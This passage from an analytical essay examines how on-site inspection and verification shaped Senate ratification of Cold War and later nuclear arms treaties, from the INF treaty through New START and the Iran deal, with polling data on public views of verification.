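Specialists said openly that verification would be imperfect. Michael Krepon, a verification expert at the Carnegie Endowment, had low confidence that the Soviet inventory was correct and high confidence that the United States would detect missile tests. He expected "moderate confidence" overall and said it would never be high. Kenneth Adelman, the outgoing director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, was more hopeful about the long run. He thought a cheater could probably escape detection for the first three years, but that the chance of catching one would reach 50 percent by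 the end of that period and perhaps 90 percent in the treaty's final years.

In the earlier numerical example, a 50 percent chance of timely detection wins a doubtful legislator's support only if she thinks the chance of compliance is above 64 percent. With a 90 percent chance of detection, that threshold falls to 43 percent. So even on Adelman's figures, inspection alone could not persuade a strong sceptic to accept the risk of cheating in the early years. Supporters also had to argue that the Soviets had little reason to cheat.

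Adelman made that argument himself, pointing out that Moscow could legally aim longer-range missiles at the same European targets. Thomas Halsted, who had been the agency's director of public affairs under Jimmy Carter, agreed with him about Moscow's motives but was more critical of the inspections. In the Los Angeles Times in January 1988, he argued that Reagan and others had spent years telling the public that past treaties were unverifiable. On-site inspection therefore had to be the mainstay of this one "for political reasons", he wrote, to make it look different and better.

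Halsted thought the inspections were "oversold" and could even reduce confidence. If the United States demanded a visit because satellites or intercepts had raised a suspicion, and the inspectors found nothing, Washington might conclude that the Soviets had moved the evidence. Halsted had served the administration whose treaties Reagan attacked, so he had reason to resent the comparison. His prediction seems to have been too gloomy. The inspections continued until 2001, and Bohlen and colleagues judge that the two countries' inspection agencies and their joint commission on compliance worked effectively. But his explanation of why the treaty included inspections fits the White House's papers.

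### How the White House planned to win the Senate

On 8 July 1987, Frank Carlucci, the national security adviser, warned Howard Baker, Ronald Reagan's chief of staff, that it would be dangerous to rely on the conventional wisdom that the Senate would approve any treaty Reagan signed. Carlucci's memo is in *INF (Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces) Agreement Materials (3)*, a folder of Baker's papers at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library.

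He expected senators to look hard at verification because it was easier to understand than the technical details of weapons and appealed to Americans who were suspicious of the Soviets. It also let senators test an administration that had made a major issue of Soviet violations and of its predecessors' ineffective verification. He advised getting "the tightest possible verification arrangements" and wrote that inadequate ones would be hard to sell to Congress "no matter how organized and ardent the campaign."

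Carlucci also wanted experts to endorse the treaty. He doubted that liberal Democrats would oppose it unless recognised experts such as Senators Sam Nunn and John Glenn made opposition respectable. If Glenn attacked the verification provisions, as he had during the SALT II debate, the White House would need a supporter with comparable expertise. Carlucci also suggested asking the staff of conservative senators what "safeguards" they might want. In October he announced a small White House task force to coordinate the campaign for ratification.

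These papers are good evidence that the White House wanted verification partly for its effect on the Senate, but they do not show that it changed any senator's vote. Carlucci cited an analysis by Rand, a research organisation, suggesting that the most important factor in earlier ratification debates was how far Congress felt consulted.

The folder also shows that verification divided the administration. In a memo that Carlucci attached to his own, Weinberger warned that Reagan had publicly promised to accept only truly verifiable treaties, and that the current proposals were unlikely to set high standards. He feared that the Senate would reject a treaty with weak verification. On 18 November Richard Perle, an influential hawk who had recently left the Pentagon, telephoned the White House to say that he might not be able to support the treaty. He complained that the negotiators, in their rush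 to finish, were giving way on verification, which he called the most crucial issue. Rhett Dawson, the aide who took the call, took these concerns seriously but believed that Perle's main purpose was to protect the nomination of Frank Gaffney, an ally at the Pentagon, who resigned the next day. Perle had several reasons to be unhappy, and verification was a respectable objection for him to raise, whatever his motive.

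### The fight with the Republican right

The treaty split Reagan's party. When he signed it, Vice President George H. W. Bush was the only one of the six Republican presidential candidates who supported it wholeheartedly. According to Time, Jack Kemp, Pete du Pont, Pat Robertson and Alexander Haig opposed it, and Bob Dole said he would reserve judgment until he had read it. The Democratic candidates all supported it. Reagan made matters worse by saying that his critics had, in their deepest thoughts, accepted that war was inevitable. Howard Phillips, a conservative activist, called him "a useful idiot for Soviet propaganda".

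Better inspections would not have satisfied most of these opponents. Kemp asked for inspections of suspect sites on demand, but he also wanted the Soviets to destroy enough missiles to make the two sides equal before the United States destroyed any. In the December debate he wanted Moscow to comply with its old agreements before it got a new one. Robertson wanted a rollback of the Soviet empire. Haig, a former NATO commander, worried that removing the missiles would leave Western Europe exposed to superior Soviet conventional forces.

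Other critics attacked the idea of verification itself. Joseph Douglass, a security consultant, argued in Reason's *Trust But Verify* that American intelligence had never seen an SS-20, only canisters that it believed held missiles. The Pentagon's count assumed one missile for each launcher, while some agencies thought there might be as many as five. If Washington did not know how many missiles existed, it could not know whether the Soviets had destroyed them all. He added that detecting violations would hardly matter, because the United States had never responded strongly to earlier ones. This last objection is hard to answer with inspections, because a government can ignore the violations they expose.

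When the Senate hearings opened in January 1988, Time counted no more than a dozen opponents. Jesse Helms, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, gave Shultz a classified document that he said showed the Soviets had misled the United States about how many missiles they had. "The Soviets have a plan to cheat and are cheating," he declared. Inconsistent published totals probably added to the doubts. In December the Los Angeles Times had given the declared Soviet figure as 1,941, while Time now put the number to be eliminated at 1,752. The Soviets eventually destroyed 1,846. These figures may differ only because the missiles were counted in different ways.

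The administration responded by presenting endorsers, including Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who testified that the treaty was "militarily sufficient and adequately verifiable". "Adequately" was a more modest word than Reagan's, and some conservatives associated it with the 1970s verification standards they had rejected. By then, many senators were thinking about the next treaty, START. One Republican called the debate a dress rehearsal for it, and conservatives used the hearings to put their demands for tougher verification on record.

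Democrats controlled the Senate and wanted the treaty, but they did not want to hand the Republicans a victory in an election year. A member of the American delegation wrote in the Foreign Service Journal that the Democrats solved this by finding flaws that only they could fix. Senator Nunn argued that a double negative in one clause would let the Soviets go on producing a key part of the SS-20. The negotiators went back to Geneva and changed the wording, which irritated the Soviets but won Nunn's vote. The Senate also demanded the entire negotiating record, because the administration had earlier claimed a right to reinterpret another treaty using records that senators had not seen. The Senate approved the treaty 93 to 5 at the end of May 1988, shortly before Reagan met Gorbachev in Moscow.

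### How much of the vote was due to verification?

Thirty-four senators could have blocked the treaty. If Time's count was right, opponents needed to recruit more than twenty others, but by May they had lost supporters. Bohlen and colleagues believe the verification provisions were essential to winning Senate support, but the vote's large margin suggests many senators had other reasons to vote yes.

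Reagan's record as a hawk may also have provided political cover for the treaty. If a hawk's signature was reassuring enough, as the model of hawkish credibility predicts, strict inspections were unnecessary for that purpose. His record did not protect him from criticism by Phillips and others, who concluded that he had changed. It may have reassured moderate senators more, since they had less reason to feel betrayed.

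The treaty was also popular, and polls found that most Republicans and most of the public supported it. But its popularity is hard to separate from verification. Halsted, who disliked the emphasis on inspection, thought this emphasis was a major reason for the public's support.

The unequal cuts offered an even simpler argument. Moscow gave up more than two missiles for each American one, and a senator could see that as a good bargain without understanding portal monitoring. The imbalance also partly offset the problem of hidden missiles. If the Soviets had secretly kept another 300, they would still have destroyed 1,000 more than the United States, but they would have had 300 missiles of a kind the United States no longer possessed.

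Some senators also feared the consequences of rejecting the treaty. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a prominent conservative and Reagan's former ambassador to the United Nations, had doubts about parts of it but argued that defeating it would strengthen European fears that the United States had become ungovernable.

The August retreat comes closest to a test. The administration publicly cut back its inspection demands, leading conservatives objected, and the treaty still passed easily. This suggests the exact amount of inspection mattered little to most senators, as long as there was enough for an administration witness to describe. It doesn't show that they would have accepted a treaty with no inspectors. Reagan had attacked SALT II for lacking adequate verification guarantees, and he would have had great difficulty defending a treaty that relied on the same methods. The main benefit of the inspections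 was probably that they protected him from criticism by the standard he had applied to SALT II.

### Did inspection replace trust or depend on it?

The Americans meant inspection to replace trust, but Weinberger argued in a memo to Carlucci that effective on-site inspection itself required trust in Moscow. If the United States had that trust, he wrote, it probably would not need a treaty. He concluded that the inspections were unlikely to happen.

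Wheeler and colleagues also hold that inspection needs trust, but they argue that by 1987 Gorbachev trusted Reagan enough to accept it. They trace this change through the two leaders' meetings. Gorbachev left the Geneva summit of November 1985 thinking that he could work with Reagan, but was disappointed when Washington dismissed his plan for worldwide nuclear disarmament. The Reykjavik summit of October 1986 produced no agreement, but Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev recalled that Gorbachev never again spoke about Reagan as he had before it. Gorbachev made three major concessions in 1987. He separated the INF talks from the dispute over American missile defence in February, accepted inspections in June and agreed to the worldwide ban in July.

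Wheeler and colleagues say Gorbachev was taking two risks. Reagan might have hostile intentions, or he might mean well but be unable to deliver. By 1987 the second risk was serious, because Reagan's party had lost the Senate and the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened him. The Americans offered few concessions in return, but they showed restraint. Abraham Sofaer, Shultz's legal adviser, later described a policy of not trying to undermine the Soviet system, not letting other disputes stop the arms talks and not boasting in public about Soviet concessions. The restraint in public gave Gorbachev some political cover of his own, since American boasting would have helped his critics.

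There are other explanations for what Gorbachev did. Bohlen and colleagues find it hard to believe that the talks would have gone the same way without the American missiles in Europe, which Moscow badly wanted removed. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988) credits American persistence and the solidarity of the alliance. The Soviet economy was also in trouble. Wheeler and colleagues accept that economic weakness helped Gorbachev win support at home, but argue that his rivals for the leadership in 1985 would probably have chosen confrontation under the same pressure. This is a good argument that Gorbachev mattered, but a weaker one that his trust in Reagan did, because he also differed from his rivals in how he thought about security and reform.

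Some declassified records suggest calculation on the Soviet side. On 25 February 1987 Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to separate the INF talks from the other negotiations. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Yakovlev argued mainly from American domestic politics. He said that Reagan was weak, the right was powerful, and only a major Soviet initiative could bring the administration to serious talks before it left office. He also implied that the necessary concessions would not affect Soviet security. In April Gorbachev told the Politburo that Shultz had come to extract concessions. Gorbachev may still have trusted Reagan personally while being irritated with his government, but these records indicate that trust was at most one of several reasons.

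Like Reagan, Gorbachev faced resistance at home, in his case from the military. In 1986 the Politburo debated whether to accept inspections under an agreement on military transparency in Europe that was being negotiated in Stockholm. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, repeatedly accused the Soviet negotiator there, Oleg Grinevsky, of "state treason" for favouring them. The generals were more supportive of the INF treaty, because it would remove American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. They were angry mainly about losing the SS-23, a new and highly mobile missile. The Soviets said its range was only 400 kilometres, which would have put it outside the treaty, but Gorbachev agreed to include it, and the army had to destroy 239 of them.

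Wheeler and colleagues concede that neither leader could have won over his own sceptics without verification. This is convincing for Washington, where sceptics had demanded inspections for years, but less convincing for Moscow, where sceptics saw foreign inspectors as part of the danger. Soviet negotiators consistently asked for what Bohlen and colleagues call "optical equality", meaning that every American right should have a visible Soviet counterpart. There was little to detect at the Magna post, but it let Gorbachev point to Soviet inspectors outside an American missile plant.

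## Which other arms agreements did verification protect, and which did it not?

Reagan had a reputation as a hawk, and the INF treaty had strong inspections and lopsided terms, so the treaty cannot show which of these won over the Senate. Some other agreements had elaborate monitoring but a president whom hawkish senators distrusted, while others had a hawkish president but almost no monitoring.

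| Agreement | President and reputation | Means of verification | Outcome at home | Price to the president |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 (allowed nuclear tests only underground) | Kennedy, a Democrat with a fairly hawkish record | Remote sensors, no inspectors | Senate approved it 80–19 | Four "safeguards" drawn up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| SALT I agreements, 1972 (long-range missiles and missile defences) | Nixon, hawk | Satellites and other remote means | Senate approved both 88–2 | New submarine and bomber, which Nixon wanted anyway |
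| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Nixon, hawk (Ford was president at the vote) | Almost none | Senate approved it unanimously in 1974 | None of note |
| SALT II, 1979 (long-range missiles and bombers) | Carter, dove | Remote means, plus rules that made weapons easier to count | Carter withdrew it before a vote | Offer of about 4 percent more for defence |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 (no nuclear tests at all) | Clinton, dove | Worldwide sensor network, with inspections on request | Senate rejected it 48–51 in 1999 | Costly programme to maintain warheads without testing |
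| SORT, or Moscow Treaty, 2002 (deployed long-range warheads) | George W. Bush, hawk | Inspections under the older START I treaty | Senate approved it 95–0 in 2003 | Almost none |
| New START, 2010 (deployed long-range warheads, missiles and bombers) | Obama, dove | Its own inspections and data exchanges | Senate approved it 71–26 | About $85 billion for nuclear modernisation |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Obama, dove | International inspectors | Survived in Congress without majority support; Trump left it in 2018 | No comparable payment |

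Kreps and colleagues study four of these cases in two pairs, SALT I with SALT II and SORT with New START. Within each pair the terms and the international setting were fairly similar, but a Republican signed one treaty and a Democrat the other. They wanted to know what each president had to give in return for approval. The pairs also help in assessing verification, because the two SALT agreements relied on much the same means of monitoring.

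### Why senators doubted SALT II

Verification caused Nixon little trouble in 1972. Satellites would count Soviet missiles, and Kreps and colleagues find that senators' worries about trust and cheating were not widespread. The Joint Chiefs asked for new weapons at the last minute, and Nixon agreed to fund the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, later said the administration was "determined to do" both anyway. Henry Jackson, the Senate's leading hawk on arms control, settled for an amendment calling for equal limits in the next treaty. Alexander Haig, then Kissinger's deputy, expected difficulty from the Republican right but said its members "have nowhere else to go."

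Seven years later, verification was one of the main objections to SALT II, partly for technical reasons. In the Iranian revolution, the United States had just lost its listening posts near the Soviet border, which picked up signals from Soviet missile tests. SALT II also limited the quality of weapons, not just their number, and quality is harder to judge by satellite. According to the Heritage Foundation, the SALT treaties counted launchers because nobody could count warheads without the on-site inspection that Moscow refused. The negotiators also agreed that bombers with cruise missiles should look different from other bombers, but the Heritage Foundation objected that a cheater could use those differences to mislead.

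But Carter's reputation was also a problem. He had promised in his inaugural address to move towards eliminating nuclear weapons, and he had cancelled the B-1. After the 1978 elections Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for the National Security Council, calculated that the White House had to win over 20 of the 24 undecided senators. It needed a hawk to vouch for the treaty. To please Jackson, it had let his protégé Edward Rowny join the negotiating team, but Rowny resigned on the eve of the signing and Jackson compared the treaty to appeasement at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, came out against it in June 1979.

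That left Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat. He had concerns about verification, but he asked for defence spending to grow by at least 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, when Carter had proposed 3 percent. Carter resisted in July, gave some ground in October and announced an increase of around 4 percent on 12 December. Nunn's worries about monitoring may still have been sincere, since extra defence spending can partly make up for weak monitoring. But his demand shows that Carter could respond to those worries with spending as well as with better monitoring.

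In August 1979 Washington began arguing over a Soviet brigade that had been in Cuba since the missile crisis. SALT II had nothing to do with troops in Cuba, but Dan Caldwell, a political scientist whom Kreps and colleagues cite, argues that the affair drew attention to verification because it looked like an intelligence failure. Senators could wonder what the government was missing in Siberia if it had overlooked a brigade ninety miles from Florida. The Foreign Relations Committee still approved the treaty by 9 votes to 6 in November, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in late December ended its chances of ratification.

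Caldwell believes the Senate would have ratified SALT II in mid or late August. This can't be checked, but the committee vote suggests the treaty still had a chance in the autumn. Better monitoring probably would not have saved it in January, because the invasion of Afghanistan had changed what senators believed about Soviet intentions. In terms of the earlier numerical example, the invasion lowered q, the legislator's belief that the rival will comply, so far that a higher chance of detection makes little difference.

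### The test ban and the Iran deal

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty had far more elaborate verification than SALT II. Its designers planned more than 300 monitoring stations to detect explosions underground, in the oceans and in the air, and to sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles. Once in force, the treaty would also let members request an inspection of a suspicious site. The Senate nevertheless rejected it in October 1999, with the vote falling far short of the required two-thirds majority. Every Democrat who voted yes or no supported it, but only 7 percent of Republicans did.

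One difficulty was that the treaty banned every nuclear explosion, however small, and no sensor network can be guaranteed to detect the smallest. Shortly before the vote, the press reported that the CIA could not monitor low-yield Russian tests precisely enough to be sure of compliance. This need not have mattered under Nitze's standard of military significance, as supporters argued, but that argument required them to defend a total ban while conceding that some violations might go undetected.

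Critics also doubted that the United States could keep its own warheads reliable without testing them. Clinton had tried to meet this objection with a large research programme to maintain the arsenal. Inspections in Russia could not resolve the objection, because it concerned American weapons. So although verification was prominent in the debate, even perfect monitoring would have left opponents with a serious reason to vote no.

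The Iran nuclear deal depended on verification even more openly. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored its enrichment plants, uranium supply and centrifuge production. Obama and his secretary of state, John Kerry, told Americans that the deal did not rest on trust. Opponents also attacked the inspections, concentrating on a procedure that could give Iran up to 24 days before it had to admit inspectors to undeclared sites. They contrasted this with access at any time and place.

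Obama did not submit the Iran nuclear deal as a treaty, so he did not need 67 votes. But Congress had given itself a chance to block the deal with a resolution of disapproval. In September 2015, 58 senators, including every Republican, voted to advance that resolution, two short of the 60 they needed. The verification terms may have helped Obama hold 42 Democrats and allied independents, but they won him no Republicans. Kreps and colleagues expect polarisation to push presidents towards executive agreements of this kind. However, a later president can easily leave such an agreement.

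Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was meeting its commitments. His main complaints were that key limits would expire, that the deal did not cover missiles and that Iran was arming groups across the Middle East. Inspections could not address these complaints, because Iran could comply with every clause and still do what Trump objected to. Obama could point to verification when critics said he had trusted Iran, but it did not help him answer the charge that he had made a bad bargain.

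### What inspections did for New START

New START is the best example of verification giving a dove political cover, because inspections under START I had ended in December 2009. For the first time in many years, American inspectors had no right to visit Russian missile bases. Supporters could tell doubtful senators that a vote against the treaty was a vote to keep inspectors out. Distrust of Russia was normally a reason to reject an agreement with it, but now it was also a reason to want inspectors back.

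The new inspections also invited more scrutiny from legislators, according to Kreps and colleagues, because New START contained a newly negotiated verification system, whereas SORT had relied on one the Senate had already approved. Opponents alleged that Obama had compromised on the technology for checking compliance. They had many other objections, including that the treaty left out short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia had ten times as many as the United States, and that it might restrict American missile defences.

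Judged by its terms, New START should have passed as easily as SORT. Its limit of 1,550 deployed warheads looked stricter than SORT's range of 1,700 to 2,200, but it counted each bomber as one warhead however many the bomber carried, so by some counts SORT cut deeper. President Obama's reputation made New START harder to pass. Senator Jeff Sessions said that someone who wanted a world without nuclear weapons would not be an effective negotiator. Michael McFaul, who worked on Russia at Obama's National Security Council, told Kreps that Bush could have relied on saying "trust us", whereas legislators doubted that Obama had got the best deal available.

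Obama needed at least nine Republican votes, and he first sought them through Jon Kyl, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate. Officials and Kyl had at least thirty exchanges between August 2009 and November 2010. When Obama submitted the treaty in May 2010, he promised $80 billion to modernise the nuclear arsenal, and after Republican gains in the November elections he raised the total to $85 billion over ten years. Kyl still withdrew his support. The administration then turned to Bob Corker, another conservative Republican, and gathered endorsements from former officials, including secretaries of state who had served the previous five Republican presidents.

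Kyl's refusal fits poorly with the theory of the ratification premium. In the model, a hawk who rejects a generous offer gives other senators a reason to think the treaty unsafe. Many senators seem to have discounted Kyl's warning, perhaps because he had long opposed arms treaties or because they suspected a partisan motive. About a third of the Republicans who voted supported the treaty. Kreps and colleagues attribute this to the money and the endorsements, and give verification only a small role. The lapse of inspections probably helped the endorsers by giving them a simple argument, but Obama still had to provide the money.

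### Agreements with little verification

A hawkish president can sometimes win approval for a treaty with much less verification, as Bush did with SORT. He negotiated it with Russia in five months and added no new inspection system. Kerry, then a Democratic senator, called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered" and described its verification as a gaping hole. The administration replied that START I's inspections were enough and that relations with Russia were improving. Kerry's attempt to strengthen verification and compliance failed 50 to 45, and Joe Biden, a fellow Democrat, voted against it. All the senators who voted then approved the treaty, including Kerry's allies, because supporters of arms control preferred a modest treaty to none.

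The Biological Weapons Convention had even less verification. It banned a whole category of weapons but created no inspectors, and a government that suspected a breach could only consult the others or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The US Senate approved the convention with no votes against. Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the treaty required the United States to give up nothing more. The Soviet Union signed the convention and went on to build a vast secret biological weapons programme, which the convention did little to expose and which the Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

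Kennedy's Limited Test Ban Treaty is an exception because a Democrat won approval for it without inspectors. It covered only the tests that remote sensors could detect with confidence and did not ban underground tests. Kennedy still had to make concessions to win approval. *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* (Ranger 1987), by a critic of arms control at the Heritage Foundation, describes how Jackson persuaded the Senate Armed Services Committee to make its support conditional on four safeguards devised by the Joint Chiefs. The safeguards were meant to protect American security under the treaty and prepare a response if the Soviets broke it. Jackson also obtained an annual report on whether the administration was carrying them out.

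### Do hawks need verification less?

The votes seem to fit the idea. In Kreps and colleagues' list, no treaty with Moscow signed by a Republican president drew more than six votes against. Results for treaties signed by Democrats ranged from unanimous approval of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty to the defeat of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Carter offered roughly the same monitoring that had satisfied the Senate under Nixon, but it was no longer enough. Bush could rely on START I's inspections, while Obama negotiated new ones and still had to make concessions to win votes.

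Some hawks did need verification, however. Nixon signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, but the Senate didn't approve it until 1990, when it voted 98–0 after the two governments had added stricter verification. Reagan also needed strict inspections, because he had attacked SALT II for lacking them.

Republican presidents may win larger majorities simply because Democratic senators have usually liked arms control. This explanation doesn't require anyone to infer anything from a hawk's signature. A Republican president starts with most of the opposition's votes and needs only part of his own party, whose doubters, as Haig saw, have few alternatives. A Democratic president has to find votes among people who dislike such treaties and may also want him to fail. Both explanations predict the same pattern of votes, and there are too few cases to tell them apart.

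The parties also changed over the period. In 1963, 76 percent of the Republicans who voted supported Kennedy's treaty, but in 2010 only 32 percent supported Obama's, so some of the apparent difference between presidents reflects the decades in which they served. Kreps and colleagues use politicians' general left-right position to measure how hawkish they are. This is a reasonable proxy, but it can't distinguish a senator who fears Russia from one who opposes Democrats. The stakes also varied between agreements. Weak monitoring was easier to accept when the United States had already abandoned the weapons, or when the cuts let both sides keep the warheads in storage.

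The comparison is harder still because governments choose how much verification to seek. They have most reason to seek strict monitoring when the rival is distrusted and the agreement is controversial, and those agreements are the most likely to run into trouble anyway. So the difficult votes on SALT II and the test ban don't show that verification failed to help, since they might have gone worse without it. It is safer to conclude that no level of verification in these cases freed a dovish president from having to seek hawkish endorsers, and that hawks could sometimes succeed with very little verification.

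### How verification can hurt the leader who relies on it

A leader who promises that an agreement will be verifiable gives opponents a standard to hold it to, and they can set that standard too high to meet. The long argument over a nuclear test ban before 1963 is an example. American officials wanted a yearly quota of on-site inspections to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. They first asked for about twenty and had come down to seven by early 1963, while Moscow, which regarded inspectors as spies, offered two or three. Americans who opposed any ban could insist on a high number without admitting their opposition. Kennedy wanted a ban but could not easily accept three inspections after his own officials had said that the country's safety required more. He and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev got around the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty.

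It is hard to prove that anyone demanded inspections in order to be refused, because a sincere sceptic would demand the same thing. The tactic can also fail. In 1987, Gorbachev accepted much of what American hardliners had expected him to reject. But whether or not the demand is sincere, it creates a political risk for the leader who wants an agreement. If the rival refuses, it seems to be hiding something, and if the leader settles for less, he seems to have given in.

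Monitoring can also cause trouble after ratification, because it rarely shows clearly whether a country has broken a treaty. The Heritage Foundation noted in 1987 that most evidence of possible violations was sketchy and that analysts were reluctant to call something a violation without proof they were unlikely to get. The best-known dispute concerned a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 required early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards, because a radar facing inwards could help to shoot down incoming missiles. The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 465 miles from the nearest border and faced inwards across more than 2,000 miles of Soviet territory. According to the Heritage Foundation, American intelligence missed it for about 18 months because it didn't know to look there.

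Photographs could show where the radar was and which way it pointed, but not what it was for. Moscow said it would track objects in space. Critics of arms control took it as preparation for a nationwide missile defence, while others thought it was a badly placed early-warning radar of little military importance. In 1987 the Senate voted 93 to 2 and the House 428 to 0 to declare the radar a violation, which left little doubt about the legal finding. People still disagreed about its significance, so each camp could draw its own lesson. Reagan had publicised Soviet violations for years, and Ranger now used those reports to argue against Reagan's own INF treaty.

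Ranger's deeper complaint was that the United States had proved a violation and done nothing about it. When a television interviewer asked Shultz what the government was doing about Krasnoyarsk, he answered, "We tell them that this is a violation." The strategist Fred Iklé had foreseen the problem in *After Detection—What?* (1961), an article Ranger quotes. Iklé argued that the risk of discovery deters a potential cheater only if he fears that the victim's reaction will do him more harm than the cheating does him good. Iklé added that democratic governments might find it politically difficult to react effectively even after detecting an evasion.

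The earlier example of the doubtful legislator can show how much this matters. There, timely detection cut her loss from cheating from 3 to 0.5, but she gets the smaller loss only if her government really does respond. If it would do so with probability r, her expected loss from cheating is

3 − 2.5dr

where d is again the chance of timely detection. When she thinks the rival equally likely to comply or cheat, she needs dr to be above 0.8. Even certain detection is not enough unless she is more than 80 percent sure of a response. If she thinks a response only as likely as not, then with perfect monitoring she would still need to put the chance of compliance above 64 percent. A president who spends years negotiating better inspections may therefore be working on the wrong number.

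Governments sometimes ignore violations they have proved. Ranger's best example comes from 1936, when an Italian heavy cruiser, the *Gorizia*, put into the British dockyard at Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion. The British measured it and found it at least 10 percent over the limit in the Washington Naval Treaty. This accidental on-site inspection gave a clear result, but Britain decided not to protest because it was trying to improve relations with Italy and wanted it to join a new naval treaty. A leader who has staked his reputation on an agreement has a similar motive to play down evidence against it. Because his opponents know this, they may discount his assurances that the agreement is working.

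Ranger wanted governments to settle the response in advance. He cited an American law of the 1930s that authorised new battleships only if the president found that another signatory of the naval treaty had begun building its own. Roosevelt made that finding, and the navy built two. Jackson's safeguards of 1963 had a similar purpose. Such arrangements make a promised response more credible, but they also commit the country to act on a finding that may be ambiguous.

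The end of the Krasnoyarsk affair counts against Ranger's pessimism. The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty but said in 1988 that it would not conclude START while the radar stood. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar broke the treaty and agreed to dismantle it. Gorbachev may have had his own reasons, since he wanted better relations with the West and had inherited the radar from his predecessors. Still, the United States had withheld something he wanted, which is the kind of response Iklé had in mind, though it came years after the detection. In the meantime, the unresolved violation had not stopped the Senate from approving the INF treaty by a huge margin.

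### Nuclear arms control since New START expired

New START ended on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Its inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. But according to *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Washington and Moscow have had no arms control treaty, tacit understanding or negotiations since New START expired, for the first time since the 1970s. Putin had offered to keep New START's numerical limits for a while. The United States did not take up the offer because it was unwilling to restrict its arsenal while China's was growing, and it wanted any new agreement to include China.

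Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) commits them to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but contains no limits and no verification. The next day, Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) quoted Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, who saw no grounds to say that formal talks would begin, either with the United States alone or among all three countries. China has long insisted that the United States and Russia cut their arsenals first. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* gives estimates of more than 600 warheads for China and more than 5,000 each for the other two.

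The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* considers an agreement among the United States, Russia and China to announce missile launches in advance one of the more feasible steps. Russia already has such agreements with the other two. A more ambitious idea is for all three to observe New START's old ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers voluntarily, which might suit China because it is unlikely to reach that number. An American president could present this as a limit on China that requires little of the United States. But the three countries would rely mainly on satellites to check compliance, and a sceptical senator would ask, as Carter's critics did in 1979, whether satellites can detect enough.

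## Does the public care whether an agreement can be verified?

Senators can question intelligence officers about what a satellite would miss, but voters usually know an arms agreement only from the news, if at all. Large majorities tell pollsters that an agreement with a rival should be verifiable. These polls don't show how much support verification adds, because people may back an agreement they think nobody can verify, or oppose a verifiable one for other reasons. Researchers could measure the effect by comparing support for the same agreement with and without inspections, but no published study seems to have done this for an arms or AI agreement with a rival.

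### What Americans told pollsters about Moscow

Most Americans distrusted the Soviet Union in the mid-1980s. In August 1987, the Heritage Foundation cited two polls to argue for strict verification. In one, reported in a 1986 issue of Public Opinion magazine, 65 percent of respondents did not trust the Soviet Union to keep its word. In the other, a June 1986 Gallup poll, 81 percent believed that Moscow had not lived up to SALT II.

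The most striking figure on verification itself is less well sourced. The polling firm Penn + Schoen surveyed Americans about arms control for the Committee on the Present Danger, a private group that had campaigned against SALT II. It found that 74 percent thought the United States should not sign an agreement if the Soviets refused to accept American verification procedures. The firm also worked for prominent Democrats, but the result comes from a conservative newspaper column that does not include the questionnaire. The Hoover Institution's *Committee on the Present Danger records, 1976-1992* lists a release of poll results from 30 November 1987, but that release covered the military balance, missile defence and Central America, so it may have come from a different poll.

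The wording makes the 74 percent hard to interpret, because respondents may have been reacting to the Soviet refusal rather than the lack of inspection. In the same poll, 72 percent liked the idea of eliminating medium-range missiles in Europe, but 83 percent opposed an agreement that nobody could verify. Respondents objected about as strongly to other flaws, with 83 percent opposing an agreement that left the Soviets ahead in nuclear weapons and 77 percent opposing one that left them ahead in conventional weapons.

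The INF treaty left the Soviets ahead in conventional weapons in Europe, but most Americans supported it anyway. In the week of the signing, Time reported a CBS/New York Times poll in which 62 percent of adults and 63 percent of Republicans liked the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Americans Look More Favorably on Soviets* reports the newspaper's own survey of 1,826 adults, which began on 10 December 1987, as Gorbachev was leaving Washington. In that survey, 72 percent favored ratification and 11 percent opposed it. Yet the same people thought, by 47 to 36 percent, that Reagan should have insisted on cuts in Soviet conventional forces before signing. Many people evidently name conditions in a poll that they don't insist on when judging an actual treaty.

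Verification seems to have been such a condition for some of them. The Los Angeles Times asked whether the United States could verify Soviet compliance "with any accuracy", and the share who thought it could was only five points larger than the share who thought it couldn't. If a fifth had no opinion, about 37 percent thought it couldn't. Only 28 percent opposed ratification or were undecided, so at least 9 percent of the sample would have supported a treaty they thought unverifiable. The actual share was probably larger, since some people must have opposed the treaty for other reasons.

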